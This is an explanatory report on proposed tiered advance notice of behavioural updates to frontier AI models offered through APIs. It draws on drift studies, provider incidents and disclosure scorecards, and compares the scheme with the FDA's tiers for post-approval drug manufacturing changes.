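# Tiered notice of updates to frontier AI models: what providers should tell the businesses that build on them

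## What a model update is and whom it affects

Tiered notice is a proposed duty for companies that offer frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A company would have to sort changes to a model in commercial use by risk and warn its business customers of the riskier changes in advance. The idea is adapted from drug regulation. In the United States, a drug maker that changes an approved product must report the change to the regulator, and the requirements are stricter for changes that could affect patients more.

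The companies in question, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are providers. A provider develops a model, usually runs it on computers under its own control, and sells access. Most customers never hold a copy. Their software sends a request over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that lets one program use another, and the answer comes back the same way. A business that builds a product or service on a provider's model is a deployer. (European Union law calls many such businesses "downstream providers" and uses "deployer" more narrowly.)

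A bank might use a rented model to check mortgage applications. An applicant uploads photographs of payslips, bank statements and a passport. The bank's software sends the images to the provider with a prompt, written instructions to extract the employer, the monthly pay and the dates, and to flag anything that does not match the application form. A clerk reviews the flagged cases. Before launch, the bank's engineers tested this document checker on a few thousand old applications with known answers, reworded the prompt until the error rate was low enough, and filed the results for the auditors. Those results apply to the model as the provider served it during testing. The provider can later change the model even if the bank's code stays the same.

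Any change by the provider that alters what the model or the system around it outputs is a behavioural update. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call an update silent when the provider does not disclose it against a named version and a date. (They also grade companies' disclosure in a public Silent Updates Scorecard.)

### Where a served model can change

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer. The model layer consists of the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A provider can change this layer by training the model further on new examples, by training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one (distillation), or by storing the same weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantization). Quantization involves no new training, but the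 rounding can still change outputs. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of deepseek-chat, a name that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept for nineteen months while using it for ten documented releases.

The terms for such changes are imprecise. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) catalogue 48 techniques for adapting a trained model and point out that "fine-tuning" can mean adjusting all the weights, adjusting some while freezing the rest, or training a small add-on module called an adapter. A provider that announces a fine-tuned version therefore tells the bank very little about how much changed.

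The system layer surrounds the weights. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to requests), safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, and the router that selects which model or server handles a request. It also includes document retrieval, tools such as web search, and settings such as how much computation the model may use on an answer. Afdideh and colleagues classify some of these parts differently. They count retrieval and prompting as ways of adapting the model, and leave safety filters out of their catalogue because filters constrain outputs without modifying the model. They accept that filters may still matter to regulators. Filters also matter to deployers, because blocking an answer changes what the deployer receives.

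Providers can change a lot at this layer without changing the weights. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, in February 2026 the company made two of its models run about 40% faster and told customers that the weights were unchanged. In November it released healthcare configurations, which pair existing models with software for clinical questions and send their web searches to a dedicated index of medical sources. OpenAI gave these configurations their own names, so in this case changing what surrounds a model was enough to make a separate product.

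The bank's case resembles an episode from September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the 22nd. Three days later it fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers the model can process. The bug had degraded both models' grasp of images, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A bank that tested its checker on the 23rd would have measured a fault that was fixed two days later, and might have written workarounds for it. OpenAI did not say whether it had changed trained parts of the model or only the code that prepares the pictures, so outsiders cannot confidently assign the fix to a layer. The distinction hardly matters to the bank, because its results would have changed under the same model name either way.

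The surface layer is the product through which people reach the model. A chatbot and an API with the same brand name can run different versions, system prompts or filters, and a provider can switch models mid-session. OpenAI offers developers a name, chat-latest, that points to whatever model currently serves paying ChatGPT users. When it last pointed that name to a new model, on 24 November 2026, it recommended the GPT-6.2 family for production use instead. So a bank employee who pastes an awkward payslip into ChatGPT to see whether "the model" can read it may not be testing the model the checker uses. The product can also vary by reseller. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure cloud runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks.

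### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

Providers give deployers some control over updates through model names. A snapshot is an identifier meant to denote one fixed version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a fixed name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Deployers pin a model by using the snapshot name instead of the alias. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, from an October snapshot to a December one, and listed the older dated name for anyone who needed it. Deployers using the alias got a different model that day without changing anything themselves, while those who had pinned the October snapshot kept it.

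Providers give different amounts of warning before they point an alias to a new version. Google promises to email customers two weeks before it changes the version behind a "latest" alias. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, and its *Models overview* advised customers to use specific versions in production.

A deployer cannot always tell a snapshot from an alias by looking at it. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, which resolves to the newest dated snapshot of that version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its names with that generation. Developers do stumble over this sort of thing. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification needed*, a developer with a dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini in production asked whether a shutdown notice covered only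 that snapshot or the undated name as well. (OpenAI's schedule lists both.)

Pinning a model version delays an update only until the provider retires that version and stops serving it. OpenAI first marks a model as deprecated, which means it has announced a shutdown date but customers can still use the model. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while notice for previews can be as short as two weeks. It reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December, sixteen months after release. A bank that pinned the snapshot could put off the change for most of that time and choose when to switch.

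Requests that still use an old model's name may fail or be sent to another model. According to Google's *model versions*, a request for a retired model on its cloud platform typically returns an error. On the Gemini API, however, Google deprecated gemini-3.7-flash on 8 October 2026, after eight weeks of general availability, and began automatically routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. In July, Google had described names of this kind as pointing to a specific stable model that "usually" does not change. An error would have stopped the bank's checker that morning and sent clerks back to reading payslips by hand. Rerouting lets the bank keep processing applications, but with a model it may never have tested. A shop with a customer-service chatbot would probably prefer rerouting, but an error seems safer for a checker whose results auditors rely on, because somebody notices it.

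Even before it is retired, a pinned snapshot doesn't fix everything that affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but warns on the same page that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that selects each piece of text from the model's probabilities) can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. If a customer sees unexpected differences on a stable ID, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. There are decent reasons to let providers change these components. A provider that had to keep an old safety classifier running for every old snapshot would also have to leave that classifier's known weaknesses unfixed.

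But "minor" describes an update's effect across all customers. Suppose a provider tightens a classifier and it starts to block photographs of passports. The bank's pinned weights are unchanged, but the blocked requests never reach them. The bank also cannot protect itself by turning the model's randomness down to zero. That setting reduces variation between runs of one snapshot, as Abraham and Bucknall observe, but does not guarantee that the snapshot will still be available next month.

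### Who feels the change

Suppose an update makes the checker start flagging payslips from one large payroll company. Applicants with those payslips wait longer for their loans. The clerks see more flags and cannot tell whether fraud has risen or the model has changed. The engineers search the bank's own code first, since that is the part they can inspect.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines this problem. Update opacity, a term from Hatherley's earlier work, arises when even expert users cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley focus on justified reliance. People who work with a system learn over months where it is dependable and where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge outdated without reducing their confidence. The clerks, for instance, may have learned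 to wave through a certain kind of flag and may keep doing so after its meaning has changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley reject the simple remedies. Disclosing nothing leaves users relying on a system that no longer behaves as they think. Full disclosure gives them more than they can read. A clinician, for example, may have access to the update documents in principle but no chance to read them during acute care. Halting all updates would fail too, because the world changes and a frozen system gradually becomes less suited to it. Someone therefore has to decide which changes to bring to whose attention, and when.

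The argument applies only partly to deployers. A bank's engineers can use software to search a long change log and rerun their tests overnight, so they can handle far more information than a clinician at a bedside, and could reasonably ask for more detail than Ferrario and Hatherley would give most users. They would still want to know which few changes deserve a week of testing.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

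A rule about updates could require different things of a provider, each of which the provider can do without the others. The least demanding is a public change log, a dated record of what changed. OpenAI's entry on the image bug is an example, since it informed customers of a fix that was already live. Advance notice means telling the affected deployers before the change takes effect, as Google commits to doing for its "latest" aliases. With a log, the bank's engineers can explain a jump in flags after it happens, while advance notice lets them prevent it if they can try the new version while the old one is still running.

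Abraham and Bucknall propose that some kinds of change should trigger disclosure and others a full re-evaluation, which means testing the changed system again. The provider can check whether the new version has gained dangerous abilities or refuses fewer harmful requests, but the bank lacks the means to do this and has little reason to. Only the bank can check whether the new version still reads payslips, because the provider does not have the payslips. A deployer therefore still needs to run its own tests, even when the provider's tests find no problems.

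Approval is a different demand because the provider cannot release the change to customers until a regulator agrees. The EU's AI Act has a similar-looking requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the provider of such a system must go through a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This requirement does not in itself oblige the provider to wait for a regulator's permission.

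### Sorting updates by risk

Tiered notice is mainly a duty to tell deployers about updates in advance. The provider would assign each behavioural update to a tier before release, and the tier would determine how early deployers are told and in how much detail. A change unlikely to alter anyone's results might need only a dated log entry. If a change looked likely to alter results for some uses, the provider would write to the affected customers beforehand and tell them what to retest. A major change would fall in the highest tier, which would require the longest notice, the fullest evidence and perhaps outside review.

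The scheme depends on what counts as a major update, and OpenAI's change log suggests that this will be hard to settle. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in the image encoder of its GPT-5.4 model and told customers that some image tasks might improve and that no action was required. After the September fix, which sounds similar, it advised them to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI called the March bug small, and the different advice may well have been justified. But only OpenAI had the measurements, and a bank could not have known in March whether its payslips were among the images affected.

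Checking how the provider sorts updates is a separate problem. Only the provider sees the whole system layer, so it could place an update in too low a tier or not report it at all, and deployers would have only the outputs as evidence.

Advance notice can do harm in an emergency. If criminals discover a prompt that makes a model write working malware, announcing the fix two weeks ahead gives them two more weeks to use the prompt and may help others find it. A duty of advance notice therefore needs an exception for urgent safety fixes, similar to the one in OpenAI's retirement policy. But if the exception is loosely worded, a provider could use it for almost any update it did not want to announce.

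## What updates have broken, and what providers disclose

The bank's document checker is invented, but updates have broken real software. The best-known measurement is now more than three years old. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. For one task, they took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, asked for code only, and sent each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of the March GPT-4's answers and 10% of the June version's.

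### Better code that would not run

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the paper had checked only whether the code ran as delivered, not whether it was correct. The June snapshot tended to add text around its code. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the software engineer Simon Willison told reporters that much of the complaint was about Markdown backticks, punctuation marks that make a chat window display a passage as code. These backticks cause an error when they are run as Python.

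In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and resubmitted the code to the judge. The March snapshot's score stayed at 52% (26 of 50 problems), while the June snapshot's rose to 70% (35 of 50). Only five of the June snapshot's answers had run as delivered.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities (what it can do given a suitable prompt) and its behaviour (what it does with the prompt it gets). They argue that fine-tuning often and easily changes behaviour while leaving most capabilities intact. Deployers' software depends on behaviour, so fine-tuning can still break it.

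Suppose the bank's prompt asks for the employer, the pay and the dates in JSON, a standard layout that programs can read. If a new version puts the same values between backticks, or adds a friendly sentence above them, the bank's software may reject the whole reply. Every payslip would then fail at once, even though the model read each one correctly. An engineer could fix this with a few lines of code that remove the extra text, and with a week's warning could have them ready before the update. Without warning, the bank would have to look for the cause after the outage had begun.

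An update can break an application by changing something as small as a capital letter. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put a yes-or-no answer inside square brackets, the March version followed the instruction 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but kept capitalising the first letter of the answer.

The same update made another kind of software work better. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside an agent, built with the programming toolkit LangChain, that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. The agent could read replies only in a set format, which the March version sometimes ignored. Its final answers exactly matched the right ones 1.2% of the time with the March version and 37.8% with the June version. The June version was also better at resisting a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. The jailbreak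 drew direct answers to 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. Zou, one of the three researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. A provider sorting this update by risk would have had the same difficulty.

The choice of test cases also matters. The first version of the paper reported a steep fall in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers, but every number in the test was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was doing the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues then tested equal numbers of primes and composites, and still measured a fall from 84% to 51%. The results probably differ because Narayanan and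 Kapoor had removed all composites with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even and the March version could identify them. Providers need to describe their tests when they report results, because even competent teams can disagree this much about one update.

### Losses inside an improvement

A deployer that tracks only average accuracy can miss problems caused by an update. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts and two collections of comments. They treated each pair of an older and a newer model as an update, which gave ten updates and 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons.

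Even when accuracy rose, the newer model almost always made some mistakes on cases that the old version had handled correctly. These mistakes are called negative flips, and Ma and colleagues found them in 10.9% of individual predictions. In the collection from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, toxic discussions accounted for 90% of the negative flips but only 42.5% of the collection. A site using the model as a moderator would have started to let through abuse that it used to catch.

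An update could help or hurt depending on how the prompt was written. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on one collection fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the plainest prompt. With a prompt that included two worked examples, it rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. The alias gpt-3.5-turbo pointed first to the March snapshot and then to the June one, so two deployers using it for the same task could have seen opposite changes in accuracy. OpenAI could not have predicted either change without knowing their prompts.

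Only one of the ten pairs was a change behind an unchanged name, so the 58.8% is not a failure rate for silent updates. The others were moves between differently named models, which a deployer makes knowingly, though sometimes because the provider is retiring the old one. The task was also narrow, and the models are now old. The negative flips are the more lasting finding, because they explain how a provider can truthfully announce an improvement while a particular customer's results get worse.

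### Faults in the serving system

In August 2025, users began to report that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic traced the reports to three bugs in the systems that serve the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's technical account of what went wrong. The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a misconfiguration that corrupted text as the servers generated it. It lasted from a few days to just over a week, depending on the model. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip. The bug interfered with the step that selects each next piece of text and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

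The 16% is the share of one model's requests that were misrouted in its worst hour, not the share that got wrong answers. Customers could not tell which of their requests had been misrouted. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which made the reports hard to connect.

The routing bug began on 5 August, according to *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice on Anthropic's status page. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, published dates for two of the bugs on the 9th, and released the post-mortem on the 17th. A deployer whose tests started failing on 6 August would have waited nearly five weeks to learn that the provider might be the cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed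 internally for too long.

Advance notice could not have prevented this, because Anthropic did not know about the bugs. But one contributing change was deliberate. According to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, a third-party summary of the company's account, the routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic changed its load balancing, the way it spreads traffic across servers, and the share rose. Almost any engineer sorting updates by risk would have put a load-balancing change in the lowest tier. Prompt notice after the provider found the fault could have helped deployers, if it gave the dates and the models concerned. The bank could then have rechecked the payslips it had processed in the affected weeks.

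Deliberate changes can get past a provider's tests too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains a run of complaints in March and April 2026 about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic had made three changes around the models:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. It restored the old default on 7 April.
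- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies, and withdrew it four days later.

Anthropic had tested the prompt line for weeks and seen no decline. When it later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

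The changes did not affect customers who called Anthropic's API directly, but they reached the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Deployers using the same Claude model could therefore have seen different results depending on whether they called the API directly or used the SDK. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). The trouble was serious for some customers, but these reactions do not show how common it was.

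Anthropic explained the first change, a lower default effort setting, in a message inside the product. It later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the new default and complaints continued. Users who read the message knew the default had changed, but they still had to work out whether their own tasks needed the old setting.

### A small test from the deployer's side

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried out testing that deployers could do themselves. They wrote 25 prompts for routine programming jobs, such as hashing passwords, validating email addresses and producing JSON, and gave them to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Each prompt had explicit requirements, such as that the code pass set tests or the reply contain only code. They ran each prompt three to five times.

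Code for databases and logins worked well across the models, but structured output did not. Sonnet 4 produced JavaScript where the prompt called for Python. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra layers of data, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing lists. A deployer that measured only whether the code worked overall could have missed these failures, which is the researchers' main argument for testing each kind of risk separately.

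The test was very small, and the researchers, who call it exploratory, report examples rather than failure rates. They generated the answers by hand through Claude's website instead of the API, so they tested the chat product, which does not show the exact version in use. Most of their comparisons are between models with different names, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong when a deployer migrates to a new model than of what can go wrong after a silent update.

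A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test the next, which Chishti and colleagues take as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. Chance is also a reasonable explanation. If a model's answer to a prompt fails 10% of the time without any update, five runs on the first day would all pass with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Five more runs on the second day would include at least one failure with probability 41%. A clean day followed by a day with a failure would therefore happen about a quarter of the time (0.59 × 0.41 ≈ 0.24). The researchers also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, and they list the number of runs needed for a stable verdict as an open problem.

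### When a named version becomes another model

Deployers choose a specific version partly to avoid this uncertainty, but providers have sometimes redirected the names of specific versions too. In May 2025 a developer asked Google's API for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, a preview dated 25 March, and received a reply labelled gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06. The developer complained in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum whose title notes a formal response from Google eight days later.

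The redirect did not cover every March name. On 7 May a user found that gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, an experimental version, still returned the March model. Another user explained in the same thread, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), that Google had redirected only the preview. Google later redirected the May preview too. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer who had noticed weaker output asked whether Google had silently redirected that version, and a reply confirmed that the name now led to gemini-2.5-pro.

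These were previews, which providers offer with fewer promises than finished models. The replies also included the name of the model that had answered, so a program that compared it with the requested name could have detected the switch on the first call. Still, a developer whose code specified the March date had good reason to expect that version.

On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash and retired V4 Flash and a related vision model (DeepSeek, 2026). It publicly announced that it was temporarily routing requests for the retired names to the new model for compatibility. The vision model's name was only 20 days old, according to DeepSeek's release list.

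DeepSeek planned to do the same with V4 Pro, one of its flagship models, routing all requests to V4.1 Flash from noon Beijing time on 14 September until a V4.1 Pro was ready. Its reason was that V4.1 Flash had beaten V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed in testing. The company also notified API users of the launch, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026).

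DeepSeek announced the redirect on 9 September, the next day postponed it to the 14th, and on the 11th decided to keep V4 Pro running, citing demand from users, according to *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. 第一财经's *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the price the same and promised separate notice of any further change.

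At peak times, V4 Pro cost 27 yuan per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while V4.1 Flash cost 8. Enough customers apparently wanted to keep the older model at more than three times the price for DeepSeek to reverse its decision, even though it considered the replacement better. DeepSeek did not publish the customers' reasons, but anyone who had already tuned prompts and tests to V4 Pro would have had an obvious reason to keep it. The version they were keeping was also recent. IT之家 had reported in August that DeepSeek moved V4 Pro from its preview to its official release without changing the model name.

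DeepSeek's customers learned of the plan early enough to get it dropped before its scheduled date, whereas the Gemini developer discovered the switch only after it had happened, from a reply. Even a few days' notice can be useful when it is too short for full testing, because customers can still object.

### What the public record contains

The Silent Updates Scorecard, published by Abraham and Bucknall in August 2026, measures how much outsiders can learn about such changes. It scores nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, services that run models for customers (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

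The main scorecard's 29 questions cover version names, change logs, retirement, differences between a company's chatbot and its API, links between safety tests and the versions customers use, the reproducibility of outputs, and support for outside monitoring. Four separate questions apply to hosts. One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and tied each score to a quoted passage with a source and a date. Where documents had changed, the rater looked up archived copies. If all nine providers scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall then searched for a counterexample.

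Providers scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23. Cohere had 22 but a slightly higher percentage, 62.9% against 62.2%, because the chatbot questions did not apply to it. Meta came last with 8 points.

The totals are a rough guide to how well a company reports updates, and the answers to individual questions are more useful. A company can earn up to three points on a question answered with a number, such as how much notice it gives before retiring a model, but one point for disclosing safety-relevant changes.

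| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Providers that have it |
|---|---|
| Version or date identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| A public change log or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Published safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on behaviour changes in existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
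| Flags on safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| The dated snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to trace an API response to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Providers document launches and prices much more reliably than changes to models already in use. All nine companies put versions or dates in their model names, but seven provide no central list showing which version an alias currently points to. This gap is probably the most immediate problem for deployers that use an alias.

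The last row of the table concerns safety evidence. OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety results for systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. But API customers request names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not link the two. A bank that pinned that snapshot could not show an auditor that the published results applied to it. Anthropic came closest to making the link. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions. Customers must still trust Anthropic that the model answering their requests is the one it tested.

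Some hosts already disclose more. Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files, so a customer can later check that the files have not changed. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the gaps elsewhere result from choices about documentation, not technical limits. That seems right for numerical precision, which takes one line to publish. It is less certain for a large provider whose filters and routers change separately from the weights, because a hash of the weights would not cover them.

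The Scorecard has several weaknesses. A co-author audited the evidence behind the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. For parts of the study, Meta offered its API only as a preview or through a waiting list, which limited what the rater could check directly. One sentence also gives the number of providers that document behaviour changes to existing versions as both "four of nine" and 3/9, though the difference hardly affects the overall picture.

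The restriction to public evidence matters more, because a provider may email its customers about an update or promise notice in a private contract, and neither would necessarily appear in public documents. The Scorecard therefore measures what a researcher, a regulator or a small customer can find out, and may understate what a large bank hears from its account manager. Abraham and Bucknall add that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

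Abraham and Bucknall's findings fit those of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader project that rates major AI developers on a wide range of disclosures. They report that its 2025 edition identified disclosure after deployment as one of the weakest areas across companies. Their Scorecard looks more closely at changes to models in use and also covers the hosts. The two sets of findings are not fully independent, because Abraham and Bucknall drew some of their questions from the Index.

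### The missing count of losses

None of these sources measures how often silent updates cause losses. Chen and colleagues and Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on test sets, Anthropic reported a share of requests, and the forum threads contain complaints from people who chose to post. Estimating losses would require knowing how many deployers used the changed version, how many of their products failed, what the failures cost, and how many failures would have happened without the update.

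The known cases could understate the problem, because a company whose product failed has little reason to publicise it, and its engineers may have blamed their own code. Complaints can also overstate it. In 2023, when many users were sure that GPT-4 had got worse, Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned another explanation, that people notice more of a model's limitations the longer they use it. A regulator could estimate what a notice duty would cost providers, but would have no figure for the losses it might prevent.

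## How drug regulators grade changes after approval

Most drug makers change how they make a tablet in the years after its approval. They replace mixers, move production to larger factories and switch to cheaper suppliers. The tablet keeps its name and looks the same, but after such a change it may dissolve more slowly or contain a new impurity.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and regulates these changes. Its main rule on them is section 314.70 in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. A new drug application (NDA) is the file of evidence on which FDA approves a drug. It describes the formula, manufacturing process, factories and quality tests, and the maker must tell FDA about every change to any of these that the file does not already allow.

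### From a change to a filing

Before distributing a drug made with a manufacturing change, the maker has to assess how the change affects the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and potency, insofar as these may affect its safety or effectiveness. In a tablet, for example, identity means that it contains the right drug, and strength means that it contains the right amount. Quality covers physical, chemical and biological properties, such as the tablet's hardness. Purity concerns contaminants and breakdown products. Potency includes how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream.

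The maker then grades the change by its potential to harm these properties, and the grade determines what the maker must file and how long it must wait. FDA's guidance document *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004) sorts common changes into tiers and gives examples for each. (An ANDA is the shorter application for a generic drug.) The examples in this table all involve moving part of a tablet's production to a different site.

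| Potential for harm | What the maker files | When it may distribute the changed drug | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Prior-approval supplement | After FDA approves the change | Moving production to a factory that FDA has never inspected for that kind of work |
| Moderate | Changes-being-effected supplement, 30 days (CBE-30) | 30 days after FDA receives the filing, unless FDA objects | Moving production of an ordinary tablet to a factory with a satisfactory inspection |
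| Moderate, in categories that FDA has singled out | Changes-being-effected supplement (CBE-0) | As soon as FDA receives the filing | Moving the last chemical stage before the active ingredient |
| Minimal | Entry in the next annual report | At once | Moving the labelling work |

Moving production to another factory can fall into different tiers for different products. For an ordinary tablet, a move to a factory with a good inspection record calls for a CBE-30. If the tablet releases its drug slowly over a day, the move generally calls for prior approval, because a small difference in production could alter the dose the patient gets each hour. When a maker combines several related changes, the guidance recommends the strictest tier that any of them would need.

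A lower tier shortens the wait more than it reduces the paperwork. A CBE-30 must contain the same information as a prior-approval supplement, including a detailed description of the change, the studies the maker did and the data from them. Even for a minor change, such as a new address for the label printer, the annual report must give a full description, the date the change took effect and the test data. A model provider that published only a dated log entry for each minor update would disclose much less than a drug maker does.

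### What FDA can do in the 30 days

The maker grades its own change, so it could choose too low a tier. The 30-day wait gives FDA time to catch this. If FDA tells the maker within that period that the change needs prior approval or that the filing lacks required information, the maker must wait until it has received the approval or supplied the information. FDA asks makers to describe each change in enough detail for its staff to judge quickly whether the tier is right.

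If FDA raises neither objection, the maker can start distributing at its own risk on day 30, before FDA has approved the change. FDA continues its review, and if it disapproves the change, it can order the maker to stop distributing the drug made that way.

FDA uses the CBE-0 route partly for changes that should make a drug safer, such as an extra quality test or a stronger label warning, where waiting could do more harm than good.

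FDA can move a change into a higher tier, but nobody has an equivalent power over advance notice to deployers. For example, DeepSeek's customers kept V4 Pro only because the company chose to listen to them.

### Where the tiers came from

The tiers grew out of laboratory research. In the 1990s FDA paid the University of Maryland and other universities to study which chemical and manufacturing changes affected the performance of ordinary tablets and capsules. FDA used the results to write guidance that kept close scrutiny for the changes most likely to matter and relaxed it for the rest. Congress put this approach into law in November 1997, in section 116 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act. FDA proposed a rule in 1999 and published the final version in April 2004.

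More than 30 companies, trade associations and others commented on the proposal. Many complained that Congress had wanted a short list of major changes and less paperwork, whereas FDA was adding categories and documentation. FDA replied that the rule would reduce the number of changes needing approval and move many others into annual reports. It also kept the regulation general and left most of the detailed sorting to guidance, which it can revise more easily. FDA can move a type of change between major and non-major as knowledge improves.

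That flexibility would suit AI, where a list of risky techniques could go out of date within a year. The research behind FDA's tiers would be harder to match. FDA knew a good deal about which changes affected tablets before it wrote them. The study by Ma and colleagues, among the more careful on model updates, covered ten updates on one narrow task. A regulator that drew up tiers for models today would rely mostly on engineers' judgement.

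### How a test supports a tier

The maker usually assesses a change by comparing test results for the drug made before and after it. FDA asks whether the two are equivalent, but adds that "equivalent does not necessarily mean identical", so somebody has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

For tablets, a common method is a dissolution test. A technician puts tablets from each version in a warm, stirred liquid and measures what percentage of the drug has dissolved at set times. The similarity factor, f2, turns the two resulting curves into one number:

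f2 = 50 · log10{100 · [1 + (1/n) Σ(R − T)²]^(−1/2)}

Here n is the number of measurement times, R is the average percentage dissolved from the old tablets at a given time, and T is the same figure for the new ones. The formula squares the gap between R and T at each time, averages the squares and converts the result to a scale on which identical curves score 100.

Suppose the new tablets lag by 5 percentage points at every measurement. The average squared gap is 25, adding 1 and taking the square root gives about 5.1, and f2 comes to about 65. With a constant lag of 10 points, f2 is about 50, which is the usual pass mark. In effect, regulators tolerate a difference of about 10 points for most tablets. Squaring makes large gaps count heavily, so four measurements with three perfect matches and one gap of 20 points also score about 50.

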